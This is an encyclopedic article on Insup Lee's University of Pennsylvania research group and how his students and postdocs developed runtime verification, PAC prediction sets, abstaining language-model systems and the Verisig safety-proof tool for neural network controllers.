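# Insup Lee's students and their work on trustworthy machine learning

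## Insup Lee's research group and the students who turned to machine learning

Insup Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he has taught since 1983. In 2008 he co-founded the PRECISE Center, which he still directs. It is a laboratory for embedded computing, meaning the computers inside other machines such as pacemakers, cars and aircraft. According to Penn's profile *Insup Lee*, his research focuses mainly on the correctness, safety and security of embedded systems that people's lives depend on.

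For most of his career, that meant software written by people. Around 2018, several of his doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers began to study what guarantees they could give about neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. They are best known for prediction sets, which contain the true answer at a stated rate; safety proofs for machines controlled by neural networks; and detectors for inputs unlike the training data.

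Lee's early students mostly worked on real-time systems, in which a correct result that arrives late counts as a failure. Lee's list of former students begins in 1987 and includes Richard Gerber, who developed a model of distributed real-time systems in 1991, and Insik Shin, who wrote a 2006 thesis on a compositional framework for embedded ones. A scheduler decides which task gets the processor at each moment, so that every task meets its deadline. In the compositional approach, engineers analyse each component alone, summarise how much processor time it needs, and check whether the system can meet all of these needs together.

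Medical devices became a second specialty. According to the encyclopedia article *Insup Lee*, a team that included Lee won a health-care innovation award in 2007 for getting medical devices to work together, and BaekGyu Kim wrote a 2015 thesis under him on software for an infusion pump. Such a pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, is an example of a cyber-physical system, a machine whose software senses and acts on the physical world.

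### Checking a program while it runs

Run-time verification, which means checking a program against a formal specification while it runs, is the part of Lee's earlier work most relevant to what his students did later. *Java-MaC* (Kim, Kannan and colleagues, 2001) presents his group's tool of that name as a way to fill a gap between two established methods, formal verification and testing. Formal verification can prove a design correct, but the finished code contains more detail than the design and may not follow it. Testing runs the finished code, but only on the inputs somebody thought to try. Neither method can show whether the current run is correct.

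A user of Java-MaC writes two specifications. The first states the requirements in terms of abstract events, and the second ties those events to variables in the code. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the gate controller of a railway crossing. The requirements refer to a train being in the crossing, but the program stores only a number for the train's position, so the second specification defines "train in crossing" as a position below 800. Java-MaC then generates a filter, an event recogniser and a checker. The filter, which the tool inserts into the compiled program, reports each change in the relevant variables. The event recogniser turns these reports into events, and the checker compares the history of events with the requirements.

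The checker examines only the program's past behavior, because a finite stretch of that history is enough to reveal any violation of a safety requirement. As a result, the time to process each observation grows in proportion to the length of the formula and does not depend on how long the program has been running.

The Runtime Verification conference (RV) gave the paper its 2019 *Test of Time Award* for lasting impact. Lee, Kannan, Kim and colleagues used the occasion to review their earlier work in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, and they were fairly critical of it. They had run the checker separately from the program to save time, but later found that sending observations elsewhere often adds more overhead than checking them on the spot. They also concede that an alarm during a mission may come too late to help.

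One remedy they propose is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof, so that operators learn when the proof no longer applies, possibly before anything goes wrong. Their examples include learning-based systems, whose designers assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. Checking that assumption requires statistical monitoring, which Kannan and colleagues judged to be much less formal than logic-based monitoring, with much work left to do.

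### What the Pentagon asked for

By then the group had money for some of that work. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was running a programme on the safety of autonomous machines with learned components. In August 2017 the programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, had complained to prospective bidders that the best existing methods of assurance applied only to systems that do not learn and that operate in well-understood environments (*Assured Autonomy*, 2017). The programme's goal, according to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page, is "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time and then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it in operation.

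Neema asked for formal verification that could handle learned components, and for monitors, including ones that detect when the data have shifted away from the training data and estimate how well the learned component still performs. He also wanted computers to be able to re-evaluate assurance cases, which are structured arguments leading from evidence to a safety claim, while the machine operates. His illustrative targets were to extend verification from systems with 20 dimensions and one or two learned components to systems with 100 dimensions and four to six, and to cut the overhead of monitoring from 50% to 10%.

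Penn's share came through contract FA8750-18-C-0090 from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) credits the contract with supporting its method of proving neural network controllers safe. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) credits it with supporting an early method of building prediction sets. Both papers also had support from the National Science Foundation. Kannan and colleagues credit the contract with supporting recent extensions of run-time monitoring. Penn and Vanderbilt University also worked with Northrop Grumman on an autonomous undersea vehicle that had to inspect equipment on the seafloor without a prior map of the area, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

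The group's later output closely matches Neema's list, which suggests that Lee did not set its direction alone. Verifying learned components and detecting shifted data were on a public agenda that other teams also took up. HRL Laboratories, for example, combined computer-checked proofs with a monitor that measured how far a vehicle had strayed from its mathematical model. Still, Lee's group was an obvious candidate for the work because it had two decades of experience in monitoring software, largely through Lee and his longtime colleague Oleg Sokolsky.

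### Two kinds of guarantee

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and Ivanov and colleagues assume they do. The trained network is then an ordinary, though unwieldy, mathematical function, so mathematicians can prove things about it.

The training examples are a poor guide to how often such a network errs. Park and colleagues point out that deep networks typically fit their training data too closely and so are overconfident. The usual solution is to hold back some labelled examples from training, as a calibration set, and evaluate the network on those.

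Testing a fixed rule on a calibration set can give a guarantee about its error rate. If the rule errs on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it gets n independent examples all right is below 0.99ⁿ, which is less than one in 100,000 for n = 1,146. An engineer who sees 1,146 correct answers and no errors can therefore rule out an error rate above 1%, with a very small risk that the draw was lucky. Park and colleagues use a more general version of this argument that tolerates some errors on the calibration set.

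The argument requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. The data the network is used on must also come from that distribution. If it doesn't, statisticians call the change a distribution shift. This happens, for example, when a camera system is calibrated in summer and then driven in snow. If only the inputs change, and the right answer for any given input stays the same, the shift is a covariate shift.

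Park and colleagues' guarantee has the following form, where C(x) is the set of answers that the method gives for input x and y is the true answer:

P( P( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new inputs, and the outer one is over the draw of the calibration set. Their experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, so unless the calibration set was extremely unrepresentative, the sets miss the true answer for at most 1% of new inputs. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It allows errors and does not identify which inputs will produce them.

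Ivanov and colleagues prove something of a different character:

ξ(X₀) ⇒ ψ(x(t)) for all t ≥ 0

If the machine starts in any state that satisfies the condition ξ, then every state it reaches later satisfies ψ. For a car that must brake for an obstacle, the proof would cover every starting speed and distance within the stated bounds, including combinations that a random sample would almost never contain. A single crash from within those bounds would refute it. The proof requires a mathematical model of how the car moves, and if that model is wrong about the brakes, the theorem may not hold for the actual car, even though it still holds for the model. The statistical guarantee needs no such model, but it no longer holds under distribution shift.

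### The students and the postdocs

Radoslav Ivanov came first and is something of an exception, since his doctorate was not about neural networks. His dissertation, *Context-Aware Sensor Fusion for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), dealt with machines whose sensors fail or come under attack. Lee supervised it with James Weimer. Verisig followed in 2018, after the degree. Ivanov stayed at Penn as a postdoc with George Pappas and Rajeev Alur, both co-authors of Verisig, and is now an assistant professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to his own page.

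Sangdon Park's thesis, *Uncertainty estimation toward safe AI* (2021), covered both i.i.d. data and covariate shift. Lee and Osbert Bastani supervised it. Weimer's undated page at the University of Pennsylvania lists Park among the students he co-advised with Lee, so Park may have had three supervisors. According to the encyclopedia article, Bastani also co-supervised Shuo Li, who finished in 2025 with *Towards Trustworthy Large Language Models*.

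Sokolsky, a co-author of Java-MaC and a former postdoc of Lee's, co-advised two more students. In *Screening Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Reliable AI Predictions* (2023), Ramneet Kaur built detectors with a bounded rate of false alarms. Kaur came to the subject from run-time verification. In 2018, Kaur, Lee, Sokolsky and others published a method for monitoring temporal-logic specifications, which Kannan and colleagues cite as a first attempt to combine logical checking with statistical detection of events. Xiayan Ji's dissertation, *Reliable Anomaly Detection with Explanation and Feedback* (2025), includes PAC-Wrap, a detection method that Ji developed with Li.

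Matthew Cleaveland earned his degree in electrical and systems engineering, advised by Lee and Pappas. *Scalable and Risk-Aware Verification of Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cleaveland, 2024) speeds up the exhaustive analysis of probabilistic models. It also uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate a model's outputs on held-out data, to bound the errors of programs that predict where moving objects will go.

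Sydney Pugh returned to the group's medical work in *Weakly-Supervised Evaluation of Medical AI Systems* (2024), looking for cheaper ways to evaluate medical AI than a full clinical trial. Lee and Weimer advised Pugh, who is now a postdoc at Penn with Kevin Johnson, working on early detection of cognitive decline. Kaustubh Sridhar finished in 2025 with *Training Adaptive and Sample-Efficient Autonomous Agents*. The encyclopedia article lists no co-adviser for Sridhar, although he wrote several papers with Weimer and with the roboticist Dinesh Jayaraman.

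Some of Lee's postdocs mattered as much to this work as the students did. Weimer had become a research assistant professor by 2017 and, as the names above show, was a second adviser to much of the group. The joint papers in dblp's *Insup Lee 0001*, a page of the computer science bibliography, show what the others worked on:

- Ivan Ruchkin, now at the University of Florida, combined monitors for the separate assumptions behind a safety proof into one overall measure of confidence.
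- Souradeep Dutta worked with Kaur on detecting distribution shift and with Sridhar on networks that learn by imitation.
- Michele Caprio brought in imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by a set of distributions where standard methods use one.
- Yiannis Kantaros worked with Kaur on detecting physical attacks on camera images, and with Cleaveland on planning for robots.

### What would count as Lee's influence

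Supervision is the easiest evidence to find, but it is weak on its own. Seven of the eight students had a second adviser on record, and the technical idea in a thesis may have come from either adviser or from the student.

Joint papers show somewhat more, but Lee has too many to have worked closely on all of them. By 2025 dblp listed 367 conference papers and 106 journal articles under his name. The order of names is a hint to who led a project, since computer scientists often, but not always, list the lead senior researcher last. Lee is last on Kaur's main papers and on Verisig. Bastani is last on Park's 2022 papers on prediction sets and on Li's 2024 paper about question answering.

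Work that continues after someone leaves the group is better evidence of Lee's influence, because he no longer controls their funding or degree. Ivanov and Ruchkin are at different universities but now share a National Science Foundation project on perception and control in cyber-physical systems. Even this may not be due to Lee, since Ivanov's postdoctoral mentors work on related problems.

Former students' own students may take up the same questions without ever having worked with Lee, but this evidence takes the longest to appear. Lee's earlier students have had time to train students of their own. Mahesh Viswanathan, a co-author of Java-MaC, went to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Moonzoo Kim, the tool's first author, and Shin both went to KAIST in South Korea. Most of the machine learning group graduated in 2023 or later, so they have had less time.

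In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Ivanov thanks Lee for guidance and for encouragement when things went badly, and writes that Lee taught him to "think independently and critically" while keeping an open mind. He thanks Weimer for endless arguments, and a third adviser, Miroslav Pajic, for turning "a cheeky undergrad into a professional researcher". Acknowledgements are usually polite, so they are limited evidence. But Ivanov credits Lee with habits of mind and names no particular technique, which fits with his changing subject soon after graduating.

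## Sangdon Park, Shuo Li and prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

An image classifier normally returns a single label. A prediction set is a list of labels that gets longer when the network's confidence is low, and the engineer decides in advance how often the list may omit the true label. Sangdon Park developed a way to build such sets for neural networks while at Penn. Shuo Li, a co-author on several of Park's papers, later applied the idea to question answering with language models.

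The sets must satisfy the PAC guarantee described earlier, with ε as the permitted error rate and δ as the risk of an unlucky calibration set. A set containing every possible label would always satisfy it, so the sets also have to be as small as possible.

### What the guarantee covers

Calibrated confidence scores are different from sets with a guaranteed error rate. A network's probabilities are calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives 80%, about 80% turn out right. In their 2020 paper, Park and colleagues tried building sets from confidence scores by adding labels, most probable first, until the probabilities summed to 99%. This did not reliably keep errors below 1%. With calibrated scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it came close, but the sets were much larger than those from their own method.

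Ordinary conformal prediction has a marginal guarantee, which averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over new inputs. This averaging matters when the calibration set is small. With 100 examples and a 10% target, the standard conformal rule places its threshold so that nine of the 100 are misses. The error rate then averages just under 10% over many calibration sets, but about 45% of those sets produce a rate above 10%. An engineer has only one calibration set and can't tell which kind it is. The PAC guarantee limits the probability of drawing a set that produces an error rate above the target to at most δ.

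A guarantee for each input would be stronger than either. It would assure a doctor that the list for this particular patient has at least a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis. In general, no method can provide this with sets of a useful size, because the calibration set will rarely contain a second patient with exactly the same data, and without assumptions about how similar patients compare, data from other patients provide no information about this one. PAC sets are right on average over patients, so the misses could fall mostly on one group. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) call the per-input guarantee hard to ensure in practice and aim for the average instead, though they add that their approach extends readily to guarantees for chosen subgroups.

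### Choosing the threshold

The 2020 algorithm starts from a trained network that gives each label y a probability f(y | x). It first applies temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power τ and rescales the results to sum to one. It chooses τ using a small second training set, and a value below 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident network.

This changes how labels compare between images, though it never changes their order for a single image. Suppose the network gives three labels ⅓ each for one image, and ¾, ¼ and 0 for another. Any cutoff low enough to admit the second image's second label also admits all three labels for the first. After strong flattening, the second image has roughly ½, ½ and 0, while the first is unchanged. A cutoff of 0.4 then admits the second image's two plausible labels and none of the first's. The guarantee holds with or without this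 adjustment, but whether the sets get smaller overall depends on the network. Park and colleagues found that the adjustment shrank them for the image classifier AlexNet and enlarged them for another, GoogLeNet.

Next, the algorithm defines the set for an input as all labels with probability at least e^(−T):

C_T(x) = { y : f(y | x) ≥ e^(−T) }

A larger T means a lower cutoff and larger sets. Everything now depends on this one number.

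The third step fixes how many calibration examples the sets may miss. This is the largest k for which

Σ_{i=0}^{k} (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ

The sum is the probability of k or fewer misses among n independent examples when the true error rate is exactly ε. If the sum is below δ, so few misses would be very unlikely unless the true error rate were below ε.

Finally, the algorithm sorts the calibration examples by the probability the network gave the true label, lowest first, and puts the cutoff at example k + 1. The prediction sets miss the true label for the first k examples and contain it for the rest.

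With 100 calibration examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sum is 0.024 for k = 4 and 0.058 for k = 5. The second value exceeds δ, so k is 4, and the cutoff is the fifth-lowest probability given to a true label. If that is 0.03, the set for any new image contains every label with a probability of at least 3%, and T is about 3.5. With fewer than 29 examples, even k = 0 gives a sum above δ, and the set must include all labels to keep the guarantee.

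The proof uses the fact that the sets are nested. Let T* be the value at which the true error rate is exactly ε. The algorithm fails only if it picks a T below T*, which makes its sets too small. The sets at T* contain those smaller sets, so if the smaller sets miss at most k calibration examples, the sets at T* also miss at most k. But the sets at T* miss each example with probability ε, independently of the others, and k was chosen in the third step so that k or fewer misses occur with probability below δ. Apart from a technical condition that rules out ties, the proof assumes nothing about the network, though a poor network produces larger sets.

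### ImageNet, and what Vovk had already proved

The main test used ResNet, a standard image classifier, with 20,000 calibration images, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The textbook bound for such problems is based on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is. This bound has to hold for all values of T at once, and here it adds a safety margin of about 3.5 percentage points to the error rate seen on the calibration set. The allowed error rate is only 1%, so no value of T passes, even one with no misses. Under the binomial bound, a value of T can pass with up to roughly 140 misses, compared with the average of 200 that a true error rate of 1% would produce.

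As one would hope, the sets were substantially larger for images that ResNet mislabelled than for those it got right. When Park and colleagues repeated the test with AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the measured error rates were 0.66% and 0.61%, both under 1%. They also built sets for the position of a moving object in a video and for the path of a simulated running robot over 20 time steps. A self-driving car could use path sets like these to stay clear of every route a pedestrian might plausibly take.

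The core mathematics was not new. Park and colleagues acknowledge that, with some work, their theorem can be shown to be equivalent to one published in 2013 by Vladimir Vovk, a founder of conformal prediction. Statisticians had studied the same kind of guarantee, under the name "tolerance regions", since a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks. The Penn group's claimed contributions were an explicit and efficient algorithm, the use of calibrated scores to make the sets suit deep networks, the link to learning theory and the extension to learned models of motion. These are real contributions, but they consist mostly of engineering and adapting existing statistics to machine learning.

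### When the calibration data come from the wrong place

The binomial argument requires the number of calibration examples to be fixed beforehand, as well as i.i.d. data from the right distribution. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (2026) points out that standard conformal and PAC methods both assume this fixed number, so an engineer who keeps collecting data until the sets look small enough loses the usual guarantee.

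Distribution shift is the more common problem, and the 2021 paper deals with covariate shift. Suppose that half of a car's calibration images are from daytime and half from night, but the car will drive only at night. We can then calibrate on the night images alone. Rejection sampling generalises this. Each calibration input x has an importance weight w(x), which is how many times more likely x is in use than in the calibration data. The algorithm keeps each example with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest possible weight. In the car example, night images have weight 2 and daytime images weight 0, so the algorithm keeps only the night images, and all of them. The remaining examples are an i.i.d. sample from the new distribution, so the binomial bound applies to them. This leaves less data for calibration, because the algorithm keeps only one in b examples on average.

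In practice the weights are unknown, so Park and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use it to estimate an interval for each weight. They then assume the highest error rate the intervals allow, giving an example the highest weight in its interval if the prediction sets miss it and the lowest otherwise.

They tested the method with ε = 0.1 on DomainNet, which has 345 labels and images in six styles, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, after adding corruptions such as noise to the photographs. The table compares its results with those of the 2020 method, averaged over 100 trials.

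| Images in use | Error, 2020 method | Labels per set | Error, shift method | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4% | 10.5 | 7.0% | 17.0 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7% | 9.3 | 6.1% | 35.8 |

The new method kept the error rate below 10% on every shift, but a list of 216 labels out of 345 is of little use. Park and colleagues attributed the length to the underlying classifier, which mislabelled 71% of the infographics. That explanation is fair, because a set can't be both short and reliable when the classifier is so inaccurate. But even without a shift, allowing for uncertain weights lengthened the lists by about 60%.

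The method also assumes that the change is a pure covariate shift, that the weights have an upper limit, and that unlabelled examples from the new setting are available. As Park's thesis abstract notes, the distributions of inputs must also be smooth. The user picks the smoothness parameter, and the 2021 paper leaves a rigorous way of estimating it to future work. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. According to *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022), PAC prediction sets are uninformative if the shift is completely unknown.

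### Questions answered in free text

Park left Penn in 2021 for a postdoc with Taesoo Kim at Georgia Tech, according to Park's CV, and much of the work there was in computer security. One paper with Kim and Bastani applied conformal methods to blockchain oracles, the services that supply outside data to programs on a blockchain. Park has been an assistant professor at POSTECH, a university in Pohang, South Korea, since August 2023. Park's home page lists Park as a member of Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

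Li, Park, Insup Lee and Bastani meanwhile turned to language models, which often state falsehoods with confidence. A common remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant passages, for example in Wikipedia, and the model answers from them. This can fail because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may misuse a good one. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds a prediction set for each step. The first is a set of passages that contains the most relevant one at a stated rate. The system then builds a set of answers for each of those passages and returns all the answers together. If the passage sets miss 4% of the time and the answer sets 6%, the combined error rate is at most 10%.

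Language models complicate the second step because they can word the same answer in many ways. TRAQ samples 30 responses for each passage, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the size of each group as the model's confidence in that answer. This works even with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available to users. TRAQ then searches for the split of the error allowance between the two steps that gives the smallest sets.

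The tests used four collections of questions, with 300 calibration questions from each, and two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Coverage was close to the target or above it. At target rates of 80% and 90%, the search shrank the sets by 16.2% on average, but it usually made little difference at lower rates. One question was who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. Standard retrieval missed the right answer, James Mason, while TRAQ returned him in a list of five names that also included Lady Gaga and Garland.

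A set of five answers is smaller than average. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the sets held on average 8.9 distinct answers to biomedical questions and 12.6 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. For the PAC version, the averages were 16.3 and 21.3. The selection of questions also favoured the method. Li and colleagues kept only questions for which the retriever's top 20 passages included the relevant one and the model's sampled answers included a right one. If none of the samples is right, a set built from them can't contain a right answer. They propose retrieving more passages, and adding "I do not know" to the set when the model cannot answer.

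A harder objection is that TRAQ can misjudge whether two responses give the same answer. It groups responses by word overlap or with a second model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and either method can make mistakes. Li and colleagues reply that the guarantee holds whatever measure they use, because a bad one only makes the sets larger, and that the method still worked when they switched to a different measure. But this reply covers only how the sets are built. The guarantee also depends on the test for whether an answer is correct, which again used word overlap with the reference answer, at a fairly low threshold. Li continued to work on language models for the 2025 thesis.

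### Answering or abstaining

At POSTECH, Park's group largely stopped using prediction sets for free text. In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Minjae Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that sets drawn from unlimited possible sentences are often uninformative, and that someone still has to pick one answer, which can introduce bias. Their system gives a single answer or says "I don't know". The PAC guarantee now applies to the false discovery rate, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives.

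They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference answer follows from it. An exact comparison would reject "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" because the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton", while entailment accepts it. People had to label thousands of answers by this criterion, so the group developed a method that also learns from unlabelled ones. A model predicts the missing labels, and a conformal bound limits how often it passes a wrong answer as right. The true error rate equals the share of answers that the model marks wrong, plus the share that are wrong but pass, minus the share that are right but rejected. Bounding each of these three terms bounds the error rate.

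With a permitted error rate of 25% and δ = 0.02, GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the questions and got 16% of those wrong. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, answered 32% and got 7% of those wrong. Both error rates are well below 25%, so the system abstained more often than it had to. Minjae Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say they may need a tighter bound. They also note that the method still requires i.i.d. data.

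*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Minjae Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops that requirement and uses no calibration set. Questions arrive one at a time, possibly from an adversary who reacts to the system's past behavior. For each question, the system picks a confidence threshold, answers only if its confidence reaches that threshold, and receives a thumbs up or down. This paper is probably the work that won a finalist award in August 2025 under the name "Online Selective Generation".

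The problem is then a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one chosen. The options here are 1,000 thresholds, and known bandit algorithms do almost as well in the long run as the best single threshold. The paper's main lemma converts this guarantee into a limit on wrong answers. The paper's second idea is to apply one piece of feedback to many thresholds. If the system answers with confidence 0.7 and the user marks the answer wrong, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same mistake. Without this shared feedback, the theoretical bound on the system's losses would be larger by a factor of about √1,000, or 32.

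In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, GPT-5.4's error rate fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% when it always answered. The theorem's bound is much looser than the experimental results. With 30,000 questions and δ = 0.05, it allows the number of wrong answers to exceed the target by up to about 7.5% of all questions, which is more than the 5% target used in one of the tests. The feedback came from a smaller model that agreed with human judges on about 92% of answers in a check, and the 8% disagreement rate is large compared with a target of 5% or 10%.

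The earlier objection about averages applies here too. The researchers mixed two collections of questions, the easier TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, again with a 10% target. When 80% of the stream came from the harder collection, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8% if the easy questions were spread evenly through the stream and 11.1% if they all came first. Across the mixtures they tried, error rates stayed at roughly 5–7% on the easy questions and 16–21% on the hard ones. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each collection. A user who asked only hard questions, on a system shared with people asking easy ones, would have received wrong answers at up to about twice the target rate.

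## Radoslav Ivanov and safety proofs for neural network controllers

Radoslav Ivanov's best-known work is Verisig, a tool that tries to prove that a machine controlled by a neural network never reaches a dangerous state. Both versions of Verisig date from his postdoc with Alur and Pappas, which lasted until December 2021, according to his CV. Lee and Weimer, who had supervised his thesis on using sensor fusion to defend against attacks, were co-authors but no longer his advisers.

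### Proving safety from every starting state

A neural network controller and the machine it controls form a closed loop. The network issues a command, the machine moves, and the sensors send back new readings that determine the next command. A safety proof must show that, from every starting state in a given region, the machine never enters an unsafe state.

A proof about the network's outputs alone does not show that the whole system is safe. Even if a network provably brakes whenever an obstacle is within ten metres, the car may still hit the obstacle if it arrives too fast to stop. Whether it can stop depends on the brakes and on the network's earlier commands. Ivanov and colleagues note that the tools then available for checking networks handled only piecewise-linear formulas, so they could not represent how most machines move.

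A simulation includes the machine, but each run tests only one of infinitely many starting states. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. The tool begins with all the permitted starting states, computes a set containing every state the machine could be in a moment later, and repeats this until the end of the period of interest. Computing this reachable set exactly is usually impossible, so the tool computes a somewhat larger set with a simpler shape. If the larger set contains no bad states, the machine is safe. Otherwise the answer is unknown, because the bad states may lie in the part that the approximation added.

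### Turning a network into a hybrid system

Engineers already had reachability tools for hybrid systems, mathematical models that combine continuous motion with switches between discrete modes. In a heated room, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the thermostat switches the heater on and off. Ivanov and colleagues found a way to rewrite a neural network as a hybrid system. The method works for networks whose neurons apply the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), or the similar hyperbolic tangent to a weighted sum of their inputs.

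The sigmoid solves the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). If a neuron's weighted sum is a, define g(t) = σ(at). Then g starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate

g′(t) = a · g(t) · (1 − g(t))

At t = 1 it equals σ(a), the neuron's output, so a variable that follows this equation for one unit of artificial time computes that output.

Each layer of the network becomes one mode, in which the variables for all its neurons evolve together. At t = 1 the system switches to the next mode, computing new weighted sums from the values just reached, resetting every variable to 0.5 and restarting the clock. The last mode produces the command, which goes to the hybrid model of the machine. The network and the machine form a single hybrid system, which Verisig passes to Flow*, an existing reachability tool.

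The paper's small example has two neurons and two inputs, with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 1 and 2:

h₁ = σ(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1)

h₂ = σ(0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2)

u = 3h₁ + 5h₂

At the lowest inputs, both weighted sums are 0.9. Both variables rise from 0.5 to about 0.711, and the output u is 8 × 0.711, or about 5.69. At the highest inputs, the sums are 1.4 and 1.5, the variables reach 0.802 and 0.818, and u is about 6.49. All the weights are positive, so u increases with both inputs and these two calculations give its full range. Most networks have both positive and negative weights, so the extremes can occur anywhere in the input region. Flow* therefore has to track the whole set of possible values, which it represents with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

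No algorithm can answer every reachability question about hybrid systems. Ivanov and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do so for a neural network on its own if the network has a single hidden layer and its weights meet mild conditions. For deeper networks, their result depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory. Flow*, the tool they tested, is not guaranteed to reach an answer, although it worked well in their tests.

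### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

Mountain Car is a standard problem in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. An underpowered car in a valley must first drive up the left hill to gain enough momentum to climb the right one. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses some for accelerating hard. By convention, a network has solved the problem if it averages at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove that their network, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

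They split this range into 13 intervals because the network acts very differently at the two ends of the range, which makes the approximation errors large. Verisig verified 12 of the intervals in 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the last, from −0.6 to −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample, a car that started at −0.6 and scored only 88. The conventional test would probably have missed this, since only about five of 100 random starts fall in that interval and a few scores just below 90 hardly change the average.

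In the second test, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to follow a planned path between obstacles. Ivanov and colleagues divided a 10 cm square of starting positions into 16 regions. Verisig proved for every region that the drone stays within 0.32 m of the path, close enough to avoid the obstacles. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes. The network chose among eight actions, so Verisig had to check every sequence of actions that could arise over 30 steps.

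They also compared Verisig with mixed-integer linear programming, which replaces each sigmoid with straight segments (about 100 in this test) and uses an optimiser to find the largest and smallest outputs. The linear programming method was faster for small networks and for those with few layers. But as the number of layers increased from two to ten, its running time grew exponentially, while Verisig's grew linearly. The comparison covered only the networks, since the optimiser could not handle the moving machine. It also somewhat disadvantaged the linear programming method, which was designed for networks that are already piecewise linear.

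### Verisig 2.0 and its competitors

Approximation errors accumulate as the analysis proceeds. If the true set of states is a thin diagonal strip, an upright box around it is mostly empty space, but the next step has to treat the whole box as reachable. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways in *Verisig 2.0* (2021). Preconditioning rotates the coordinates so that the box lies along the strip. When a Taylor model's error interval exceeds 1% of its total range, shrink wrapping replaces the model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval, which slows later error growth.

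The new version could also process the neurons of a layer in parallel. By this time the group had stopped using the differential equation because solving it for every neuron was slow. Instead, they approximated the sigmoid directly with a Taylor model.

Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of 17 networks from ten benchmark problems, while the original version verified 11. Verification time for a racing-car benchmark fell from more than 14 hours to 57 minutes. Almost all of that speedup came from better mathematics, since the new version took only 61 minutes on a single processor core. The largest speedup over the original was a factor of 21, on a network with three layers of 100 neurons, where using 40 cores accounted for a factor of about four. ReachNN*, a rival tool that samples the network's outputs, took 268 times as long as Verisig 2.0 on one problem but was faster on another.

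Other tools have since overtaken Verisig. *POLAR-Express* (2023) reported that its tool was the fastest and computed the tightest reachable sets in a comparison with six others. Verisig took part in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, in 2019 and 2021, but was not among the four tools in the 2026 edition (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). One problem in the 2026 edition, stabilising a cart by rotating a weight inside it, also appears in the Verisig 2.0 paper with the same starting region and goal. Verisig 2.0 needed 50 seconds with a sigmoid network. In 2026, CROWN-Reach took 7.1 seconds, CORA 4.7 and JuliaReach 0.15. The computers were different, but that is unlikely to explain a 300-fold gap. CROWN-Reach still uses Flow* for the machine's motion, as Verisig did.

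The problems that current tools work on are still small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. The largest machine models have 12 state variables, whereas DARPA's 2017 target was 100 dimensions. No tool fully solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target.

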